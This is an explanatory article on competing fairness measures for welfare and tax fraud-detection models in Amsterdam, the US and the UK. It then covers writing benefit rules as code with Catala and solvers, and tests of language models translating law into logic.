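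Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that judging which had been worth investigating was partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the manual process flagged only about 7 per cent of the people it covered. The model therefore learned from a group in which problems were far more common than among the applicants it would later score.

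The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

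### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first model that allow several comparisons between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many people in the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | How many people in the group does it wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
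| False positive rate | Of those who did nothing wrong, how many does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many did nothing wrong? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The size of the difference also varies. Non-Dutch applicants do 29 per cent worse on false positive share but 70 per cent worse on false positive rate.

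Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so the burden should fall evenly on all groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

That reasoning supports the false positive rate at least as well, because the groups differ in the share of people who could be wrongly flagged. Among non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 per cent of the whole group and 43.88 per cent of those who did nothing wrong were wrongly flagged. Those who did nothing wrong therefore make up 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3 per cent of the group, and the base rate is the remaining 59.7 per cent. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0 per cent who did nothing wrong and a base rate of 47.0 per cent.

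If the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 15 per cent in both groups, it could have reported equality on its own measure. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 37 per cent chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 40.3), compared with 28 per cent for a Dutch one (15 ÷ 53.0).

The false positive share is easier to calculate because an agency only has to investigate the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the agency also has to examine some of the people it didn't flag, so that it can estimate how many of them had done nothing wrong.

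### Why the measures cannot all be equal

This problem became well known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts which American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was much more likely to label Black defendants high-risk than white defendants. Others replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2016) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both claims could be right. In the data, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and the false positive rates were 45 and 23 per cent respectively.

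The reason is an identity, an equation that holds for any tool that flags people. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. Let D be the detection rate, the share of people with an error whom the tool flags. Wrong flags then make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group, and correct flags make up D × p. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also FDR ÷ (1 − FDR). Putting these together gives:

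FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × D

Smart Check correctly flagged 35.36 per cent of the non-Dutch group (53.04 − 17.68) and 20.88 per cent of the Dutch group (34.58 − 13.70). Dividing these shares by the base rates gives detection rates of 59.2 and 44.4 per cent.

| | p ÷ (1 − p) | FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) | D | Product | Published FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 | 43.88% |
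| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.259 | 25.86% |

The products match because the base rates come from the same published figures. The first column is the important one because, if two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same detection rate and the same false discovery rate for both must have different false positive rates.

The benefits office would face the same choice. Suppose its 10,000 applicants fall into two groups. In the smaller group, 320 of 2,000 applicants (16 per cent) made an error, and in the larger group, 480 of 8,000 (6 per cent) did. The tool finds half of the errors in each group. Each cell in the table gives the smaller group's figure first.

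| What the office equalises | People wrongly flagged | False positive share | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 100 and 400 | 5.0% and 5.0% | 6.0% and 5.3% | 38.5% and 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 84 and 376 | 4.2% and 4.7% | 5.0% and 5.0% | 34.4% and 61.0% |
| False discovery rate | 240 and 360 | 12.0% and 4.5% | 14.3% and 4.8% | 60.0% and 60.0% |

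The false positive share and the false positive rate are nearly equal here because most people in both groups did nothing wrong. The false discovery rate conflicts with both. If the office equalises it across the groups, an innocent person in the smaller group is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the larger group.

The office could equalise both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate if it gave up equal detection, but this would mean deliberately making the tool worse for one group. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false discovery rate of 60 per cent in both groups, the tool would find 52 per cent of the errors in the larger group but only 17.5 per cent in the smaller one.

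Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone picks a cut-off. Their three conditions are that a given score means the same probability in every group, that people who have the predicted property get the same average score in every group, and that people who don't have it also get the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. If the conditions hold approximately, the data must be close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to scores assigned by caseworkers as well as by software.

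The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a poor model may have large gaps on all of them, and better data could shrink several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

An equal false positive rate seems the best starting point for the benefits office, where a wrong flag delays rent money, because it compares people who did nothing to deserve the delay. But flags would then be right about two-thirds of the time for the smaller group and only 39 per cent of the time for the larger group, so caseworkers might learn to take a flag more seriously when it is about someone in the smaller group.

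Fairness measures also leave legal questions open. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined them for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that they can show the size of a difference but not whether it is justified, which population to compare people with, or how it affects the people it disadvantages.

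### Where the base rates come from

All of this takes the base rates as given, but an agency usually knows only about the errors it looked for. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants and 100 errors. If caseworkers examine half of one group and a quarter of the other at random, they will find about 50 errors in the first and 25 in the second. The recorded base rates would then be about 5 and 2.5 per cent, although the true rate in both groups is 10 per cent. A model trained on those records could flag the first group more often, and the agency could cite the impossibility result to defend the difference.

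Mistaken labels have a similar effect. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, Smart Check could learn to associate that group with more fraud. The base rates of 59.7 and 47.0 per cent are far above the 7 per cent that the manual process flagged, so they may largely reflect whom the city had chosen to investigate.

The best remedy is to examine some cases at random. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, which gives a much better picture of who makes errors than audits of suspicious returns. However, earlier research found that the random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes. An agency also has to impose checks on people it has no reason to suspect.

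### Reweighting and the live pilot

Amsterdam tried to correct the first model by reweighting the past cases in its training data. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among the investigation-worthy cases, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and error in the training data.

On the test data, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rate grew. Parents also did worse, which the city missed because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

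The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the manual process had, and was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation.

The model failed a fairness test on new applications that it had passed on old ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, among whom errors were rarer than in the training data. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained. Some of the bias may be due to chance, given the size of the pilot.

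Published accounts give different dates for the pilot. Pulitzer Center gives March 2023 as the planned start, while Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August. The city's own entry in the government's Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April–July. Both journalistic accounts say the city announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023, but Lighthouse Reports' summary page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the end of the project in autumn 2024.

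More importantly, Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot could not show whether the model was fairer than caseworkers were at the time.

Project staff wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, saying he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city had spent roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

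### Tax audits in the United States

Applying a fairness measure assumes that the agency is looking for the right thing. American tax audits show how much this assumption can matter.

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The paper found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

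Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. They kept the total number of audits the same and changed what the selection was designed to find.

| What the selection looks for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Credits that people wrongly claimed, as a model predicts them | 2.84% | 1.09% |
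| All unpaid tax, as a model predicts it | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unpaid tax, if the IRS knew the true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model designed to detect wrongly claimed credits came close to reproducing the IRS's actual disparity, while one designed to detect all unpaid tax reversed it. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the legal conditions, an error that was more common among Black claimants. The largest sums of unpaid tax came mostly from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately non-Black. Targeting all unpaid tax would also find more money per audit, though each audit would cost more.

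The disparity in the IRS's system came largely from the earlier policy choice to look for wrongly claimed credits. A conformance check that compared false discovery rates between Black and other claimants would not have tested that choice, so the system might have passed.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) define vertical equity as treating people in different circumstances in appropriately different ways. Because errors on tax returns become more common and larger as income rises, they took this to mean, roughly, that audit rates should rise with income too. They simulated about 1.1 million audits a year using a random forest model.

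| What the model predicts | Fairness rule across income groups | Revenue (billion dollars) | Audits that find no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | None | 3.05 | 3.5% |
| Chance of an error | Equal audit rates | 2.75 | 8.0% |
| Chance of an error | Equal detection rates | 0.69 | 12.4% |
| Chance of an error | Equal detection and false positive rates | 0.53 | 13.6% |
| Chance of an error | Audit rate never falls as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% |
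| Amount of unpaid tax | None | 10.22 | 23.3% |

The first model made few mistakes, but it mostly picked people with low and middle incomes for audit and ignored the richest fifth, whose tax errors were harder to predict. Adding standard fairness rules during training cut revenue by up to five-sixths. When the model had to pick a fixed number of people, its choices didn't meet those rules exactly. Predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead shifted audits towards people with high incomes and more than tripled revenue.

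This looks like one of the technical fixes that de Fine Licht recommends trying before a debate, but it leaves some people worse off. The false discovery rate (last column) rises from 3.5 to 23.3 per cent, which means about 262,000 needless audits a year instead of 39,000. The people audited needlessly have higher incomes, and whether that makes up for the larger number is a question of values.

Money also limits what the IRS can do. Audits of the richest tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million a year and chose the audits with the best return per dollar, nearly all fell on people with low incomes, partly because the IRS audits poorer people by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission of error. An office that measured efficiency by return on spending could therefore undo its work on equity without changing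 the model. The researchers did not have the IRS's confidential models, so their simulations show what such choices can do rather than exactly what the IRS did.

### Benefit advances in the United Kingdom

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Advances are early payments to people waiting for their first regular payment. The model refers requests it scores as high-risk to an official, who decides whether to pay without seeing the score. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model refers people in different groups and how often the official then refuses the advance. A refusal counts as a correct referral. The figures below cover the year to March 2025. A value of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

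| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a result good if the two measures are consistent, for example if the model refers a group more often and is also right about that group more often. It found inconsistencies for some age groups and for non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain the model. It still concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and kept using the model in the meantime.

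The 0.97 for non-UK nationals means that referrals were correct about equally often in both groups, so the false discovery rates were close. The groups differ much more on Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, which is the referral rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. Non-UK nationals had 2.27 times the referral rate and a false discovery rate at least as high, so on these figures the model wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as large a share of them.

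The department's test also passes results that look bad. It counted the result for couples as good because both of their figures were below 1, but a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. If more than about 21 per cent of single people's referrals were correct, the model wrongly referred a larger share of couples than of single people, even though it referred couples less often overall.

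How much this matters depends partly on the harm. The typical wrong referral delayed an advance by one day, which is less serious than an Amsterdam investigation, although a day can matter to someone with no money. Refusing an honest person is a worse mistake, but the measure can't detect it because the department counts the referral as correct when an official refuses the advance.

The department could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's equality questions. An earlier internal analysis had found disparities, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department agreed to publish its analyses after members of Parliament criticised it for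 not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning.

In August 2026, the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) gives as one reason that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is weak reassurance, because a model can treat groups unequally without using data on who belongs to them. Smart Check did not use nationality either, and the IRS does not know taxpayers' race.

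The department is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. That may be literally true if an official always looks at the claim first, but the people a model selects still bear the burden of a review.

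### Whether to profile claimants at all

Some critics think no choice of measure would make such tools acceptable. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022, the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that subjecting every applicant to the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

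Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting the bias for migrants as a whole could leave it in place for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Chouldechova makes the same point about COMPAS, where false positive rates still differed by race among defendants with similar criminal records. De Zwart also doubted that a government may use past data to judge what citizens will do. That objection applies less to Smart Check, because the model estimated whether an application already contained a problem, and an investigator could check whether it did.

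After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and other cases, Amnesty International argues that governments have shown they cannot be trusted with these tools. Secrecy makes this argument harder for a government to answer. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scored about a million people in a year and went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The department's transparency record for the model withholds the system architecture.

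The gains may also be small. The Advances model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. Weerts thinks profiling could be done properly in some cases, but the cost may make it better to prevent fraud instead.

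On the other side, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that cancelling it also meant choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody in Amsterdam had tried to correct systematically. Software has the advantage that researchers can rerun it with different settings, as they did with the tax audits, which is impossible with a caseworker's past decisions.

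This is a good reason to examine caseworkers, but not necessarily to keep the model. Amsterdam had already calculated how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged each group, and it could have continued after the pilot ended. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the model's critics on the council had always regarded the existing system as discriminatory.

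The benefits office could also avoid profiling by choosing applications at random. If it checked 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants, innocent people in both groups would have the same 10 per cent chance of being checked. But it would find only about 80 of the 800 errors and trouble about 920 people needlessly. The tool in the example above, when set to equal false discovery rates, also flags 1,000 people. It finds 400 errors and troubles 600 people needlessly, but innocent people in the smaller group are three times as likely to be flagged as those in the larger one. De Zwart suggests using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. A wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a delayed payment.

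## Writing the rules in code and testing them for contradictions

Once the benefits office has chosen its measures and minimum levels, a programmer has to write them as code. A limit on the gap between groups takes one line. Rules about how to treat applicants are harder to code because they have exceptions and use words that people read in different ways. Rules that each look sensible may also be impossible to follow together, and the office would do better to find such conflicts before it promises the rules to the public.

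### From a norm to code

Here are three of the office's rules on payment in pseudo-code, a mixture of ordinary language and programming.

```
RULE 1
    the office must pay a benefit by its due date

RULE 2, exception to rule 1
    if the tool has flagged the application
    the office may hold the payment for up to ten working days

RULE 3, exception to rule 2
    if the only problem is a missing payslip
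    and the applicant is at risk of eviction
    the office must pay by the due date
```

Rule 1 is an obligation. The software compares the payment date with the due date and returns a fail if the payment was late. Rule 2 is a permission, so the office can hold the payment or make it without breaking the rule. If a programmer wrote "must" instead of "may", the software would fail every caseworker who looked at a flag, found nothing wrong and paid on time.

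The exceptions set the priorities between the rules. An applicant whose earnings contradict the tax data may have to wait, because Rule 2 overrides Rule 1. An applicant who faces eviction and is missing only a payslip gets the money on time, because Rule 3 overrides Rule 2.

Programmers also have to distinguish obligations from facts. "The office pays every benefit by its due date" sounds like Rule 1, but in code it can mean that no payment is ever late. If the records contain a late payment, the software finds a contradiction in its data instead of a broken rule.

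### Rules as code in government

Rules as code is the practice of drafting or publishing law and policy in a form that a computer can execute. Researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a program in 1986, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the current practice began with New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and New South Wales made its first regulation machine-readable in 2020.

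Much of this work concerns tax and benefits. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a paper on Dutch insolvency law, explains that tax law suits the approach because it consists largely of calculations and has fewer terms of uncertain meaning.

Catala, from the French research institute Inria, is one of the best-documented languages for writing legal rules in code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) explain in *Catala* that laws usually state the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. Ordinary programs tend to handle the exceptions first. If a programmer reorders the rules to suit the computer, a lawyer will find it hard to compare the code with the law.

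Code written in Catala can follow the order of the legal text. For example, Americans who sell their main home can exclude up to 250,000 dollars of the gain from their taxable income, and a later paragraph of the law raises this limit to 500,000 for married couples who meet certain conditions. The programmer writes 250,000 as the general definition and 500,000 as an exception that applies under those conditions. A qualifying couple with a gain of 400,000 dollars then owes no tax on it, whereas 150,000 would be taxable under the general rule alone. If the programmer forgets to mark the second figure as an exception, both definitions apply to the couple, and the program stops with an error instead of choosing one.

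A lawyer and a programmer write the code together, putting each piece directly under the paragraph of law it represents. This is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions to code about 15 per cent of the section on home sales, although that part contained the section's most important exceptions.

They also coded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. Their results matched those of the official online simulator in every case they compared. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted a rule exempting one-child families in overseas territories from the income cap, and the error was then corrected.

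Matching an official calculator is a limited test, because both programs may contain the same misreading of the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds that earlier checks of coded law mostly relied on such comparisons, and proposes using independent records of real outcomes instead.

Catala's official use is still modest. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and the other with the tax authority. Publicodes, another French programming language, is already used in public services, including simulators for people starting a business and a calculator for the notice employees must give before retiring. Its makers count several million simulations a month across all its uses, including a popular carbon footprint calculator.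 These tools give people estimates, so an error may mislead them but doesn't directly stop a payment.

Putting code next to the law doesn't guarantee that lawyers will notice mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues planted an error that reversed a comparison in part of the home-sale code, then showed it to 18 law students with no programming experience. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but a benefits office that relied on such a review could still approve faulty code.

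### What a solver does

A Catala program works out the answer for one household at a time. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. It treats each unknown as a variable and searches for values that satisfy them all, using logic to rule out whole ranges of values at once. If it finds such values, it returns them as an example, and if none exist, the conditions are "unsatisfiable".

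This makes it possible to test a law before anyone applies it. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* (Merigoux, Monat and Gaie, 2020) describes a prototype that uses a solver to derive general properties of the French income tax. The benefits office could use a solver to check whether anyone would lose money by earning more. Suppose the office pays 500 euros a month to people who earn up to 1,000 euros and nothing to those who earn more. The solver might return the case of an applicant whose pay rises from 990 to 1,010 euros and whose total income falls from 1,490 to 1,010. Running the code on last year's applications would reveal this only if somebody near the limit had received a small pay rise.

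When conditions are unsatisfiable, many solvers can also return an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of the conditions that is contradictory by itself. If the office has 60 rules and the core contains five, staff can ignore the other 55 while they look for the problem.

### Five rules that cannot all hold

Suppose the office's rules and working assumptions include these five:

1. The tool flags 24 applications a week.
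2. A named official reviews every flag before the office acts on it.
3. Each review takes at least 45 minutes.
4. Staff have 12 hours a week for reviews.
5. The office decides every case within ten working days.

Twelve hours is 720 minutes, enough for 16 reviews, so the backlog grows by eight flags a week. Staff still meet the deadline at first because it gives them two weeks to catch up.

| Flags received by the end of | Total flags | Last deadline | Reviews possible by then |
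|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 24 | End of week 3 | 48 |
| Week 2 | 48 | End of week 4 | 64 |
| Week 3 | 72 | End of week 5 | 80 |
| Week 4 | 96 | End of week 6 | 96 |
| Week 5 | 120 | End of week 7 | 112 |

The office cannot meet the deadline for all the flags that arrive in the fifth week. By the end of week 7, it must have decided 120 cases, but its staff can have reviewed only 112, whatever order they work in. A manager who relied on records of late decisions would discover the problem in week 7, while a solver could detect it before the first flag arrived. The programmer must have the solver check a long enough period, because all five conditions can hold over four weeks.

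The unsatisfiable core contains all five conditions, and removing any one of them allows the other four to be met together. The solver can't determine which one the office should give up.

| What the office changes | What it would take | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | 16 a week instead of 24 | The office misses more errors |
| Review before action | Eight flags a week go without a review | Nobody answers for a third of the flags |
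| Length of a review | 30 minutes instead of 45 | Officials examine each case less carefully |
| Staff time | 18 hours a week instead of 12 | The office pays for six more hours |
| Deadline | No fixed deadline | Applicants wait longer and longer |

Extending the deadline only postpones the failure. A deadline of 20 working days instead of ten would fail for flags that arrive in the ninth week.

Choosing between these changes means choosing between efficiency, accountability and prompt payment. Some solvers accept a weight for each rule and find the set of rules to break that has the lowest total weight, but the office would then have to justify the weights, as with any weighted total.

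If managers don't choose, staff may choose without telling anyone. An official who spends 30 minutes on each flag can clear all 24 in 12 hours, and the log will show a name on every flag and no late decisions. The software would catch the broken 45-minute rule only if the log recorded how long each review took.

### Checking notices to food assistance applicants

A solver can also test whether the reason an agency gives for a decision supports that decision under the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this with CalFresh, California's part of the US food assistance programme SNAP. Counties must send people a notice explaining why they approved, refused, reduced or stopped their benefits. The researchers reconstructed 50 of these explanations from the state's public records of appeal hearings.

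OpenAI's language model o1 translated the state's eligibility rules into logic, and each rule kept a reference to the provision it came from. The model then translated the reason in each notice into the same vocabulary. The solver tested whether the rules, the reason, the facts of the case and the county's decision could all hold at once. A contradiction meant that the stated reason didn't justify the decision, although the decision could still have been right for another reason.

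One case concerned a man in San Diego County who earned $728.11 a month from a part-time job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The county stopped his food assistance because his total of $2,678.41 was above the income limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the reason the same, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income-limit provision as the source.

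Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla made an inverted copy of every case in this way, which gave them 100 tests. They also scored how well the solver located the provision behind each contradiction.

| Area of law | Correct verdicts | Score for locating the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |

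They report an overall accuracy of 97.7 per cent, though the average across the five areas is 98. The location score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and falls when the solver misses the right provision or adds wrong ones. A solver that always returned the right provision along with two wrong ones would score 0.5, about the same as the result for income. That could still save a lawyer time, since the full regulations are long.

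The inverted copies are an easy test because a notice that says someone is eligible because their income is too high contradicts itself. You can spot the contradiction without knowing the law, and agencies rarely send such notices. A notice with a realistic mistake gives a reason that fits the decision but relies on an outdated limit, counts income that the law excludes, or overlooks an exemption.

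The coded income rule might miss some of these mistakes. It makes people above the limit ineligible but leaves open what happens to people below it. If the man had earned only 1,000 dollars and the county had stopped his benefits anyway, the decision would not have contradicted this rule alone. To catch the mistake, the software would also have to check the notice's claim that his income exceeded the limit against his actual income.

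Somebody also has to give the solver the right limit. The hearing record contains two: an ordinary limit of $1,354 and a limit of $2,082 for households in a broader category of eligibility. The county used the lower limit and the researchers used the higher one. The choice didn't change the result for a man with $2,678, which exceeds both limits, but it could for somebody with $1,800.

The published sample of coded rules contains a clearer error. The regulations require students to meet at least one exemption to be eligible. The coded version treats every student as having an exemption and omits eligibility. A student without an exemption therefore contradicts the rule whatever the county decides, so even a correct refusal would fail. This may be one reason student status was the only area with wrong verdicts.

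Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's method detected violations that they had created by reversing decisions, so the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the method reveals violations even in explanations that look reasonable to human readers. They acknowledge that their controlled cases leave out much of the complexity of real ones, in which several provisions and an official's judgement may interact. The state's records also contain the outcome of each appeal, so a harder test could use notices that judges had rejected.

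### Words with an open texture

Even a perfect solver cannot apply Rule 3 until someone specifies who counts as "at risk of eviction". The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but people can reasonably disagree about roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought lawmakers could not remove all such doubts in advance, because they cannot foresee every situation in which the rule might apply.

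An applicant with a court order to leave by Friday is clearly at risk of eviction. It is less clear whether the term covers someone who has an angry letter from a landlord or is two weeks behind on rent. The programmer could define "at risk of eviction" as having a court order, which is easy to check. Applicants with only a letter would then have to wait for their money, though perhaps nobody with the authority to decide this had considered them.

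A rule can also be ambiguous even when every word is clear. Suppose the office may hold a payment "if a payslip is missing or earnings contradict the tax data and the applicant has not replied". One programmer might apply the last condition to both problems, and another only to the contradictory earnings. A solver can compare the two versions by searching for an applicant whom they treat differently. It would find that they differ only when the payslip is missing and the applicant has replied, in which case only the second programmer's version allows the office to hold the payment.

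### How often translations differ

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used this method on a larger scale. They asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a decision tree. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched concepts across the trees, and a solver then searched for cases in which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Trees that shared more of their structure were not much more likely to agree, so a lawyer can't assume that two similar trees will give the same answers.

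Some of the disagreements reflected real legal disputes. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that use biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer a person's race. The ban has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Four models exempted any use in law enforcement, while four others also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree with each other about how to interpret the exception.

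Other disagreements were simply errors. One model treated a burden-of-proof rule as an extra condition, which made it harder for a consumer to show that a contract term was unfair. Two models shared a different mistake in the same provision, and comparing them could not reveal it because the method finds only disagreements.

The models saw only the text of each provision, whereas a lawyer would also consult guidelines and court decisions. The models might have agreed more often with that material. The experiment also doesn't measure how often people disagree. In one small example of such disagreement, two teams coded the same French law on family benefits, and only one included the overseas exemption.

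Other studies measure whether models can write legal code. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid, meaning that it followed Catala's grammar, though it could still misstate the law. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) cites a study of GPT-4 in which evaluators judged 60 per cent of the model's versions of legislation at least as good as human-written ones.

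*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could translate American tax rules and cases into a working program without seeing examples. Smaller models solved at most a handful of cases this way, while each larger model solved at least 10 per cent. These models are all old now, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. The tests also concern tax or legislation in general, so the CalFresh study, with its faulty student rule, is more relevant to a benefits office.

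An office could ask a model for several translations and compare them. *Closing the Loop* reports that researchers outside law achieved 99 per cent soundness with a version of this approach. But Vernie and Grabmair's example shows that translations can also agree because they share a mistake, so a lawyer would still have to read the versions that agree.

### Finding ambiguity early

Supporters of rules as code can reply that these ambiguities were already in the law, and that coding exposes them before anyone loses money. The American rule on home sales requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years. To code it, Merigoux and colleagues had to establish how many days count as two years, and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Merigoux and others working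 on Catala also used legal analysis and interviews to uncover "micro-choices" of interpretation in French housing benefits.

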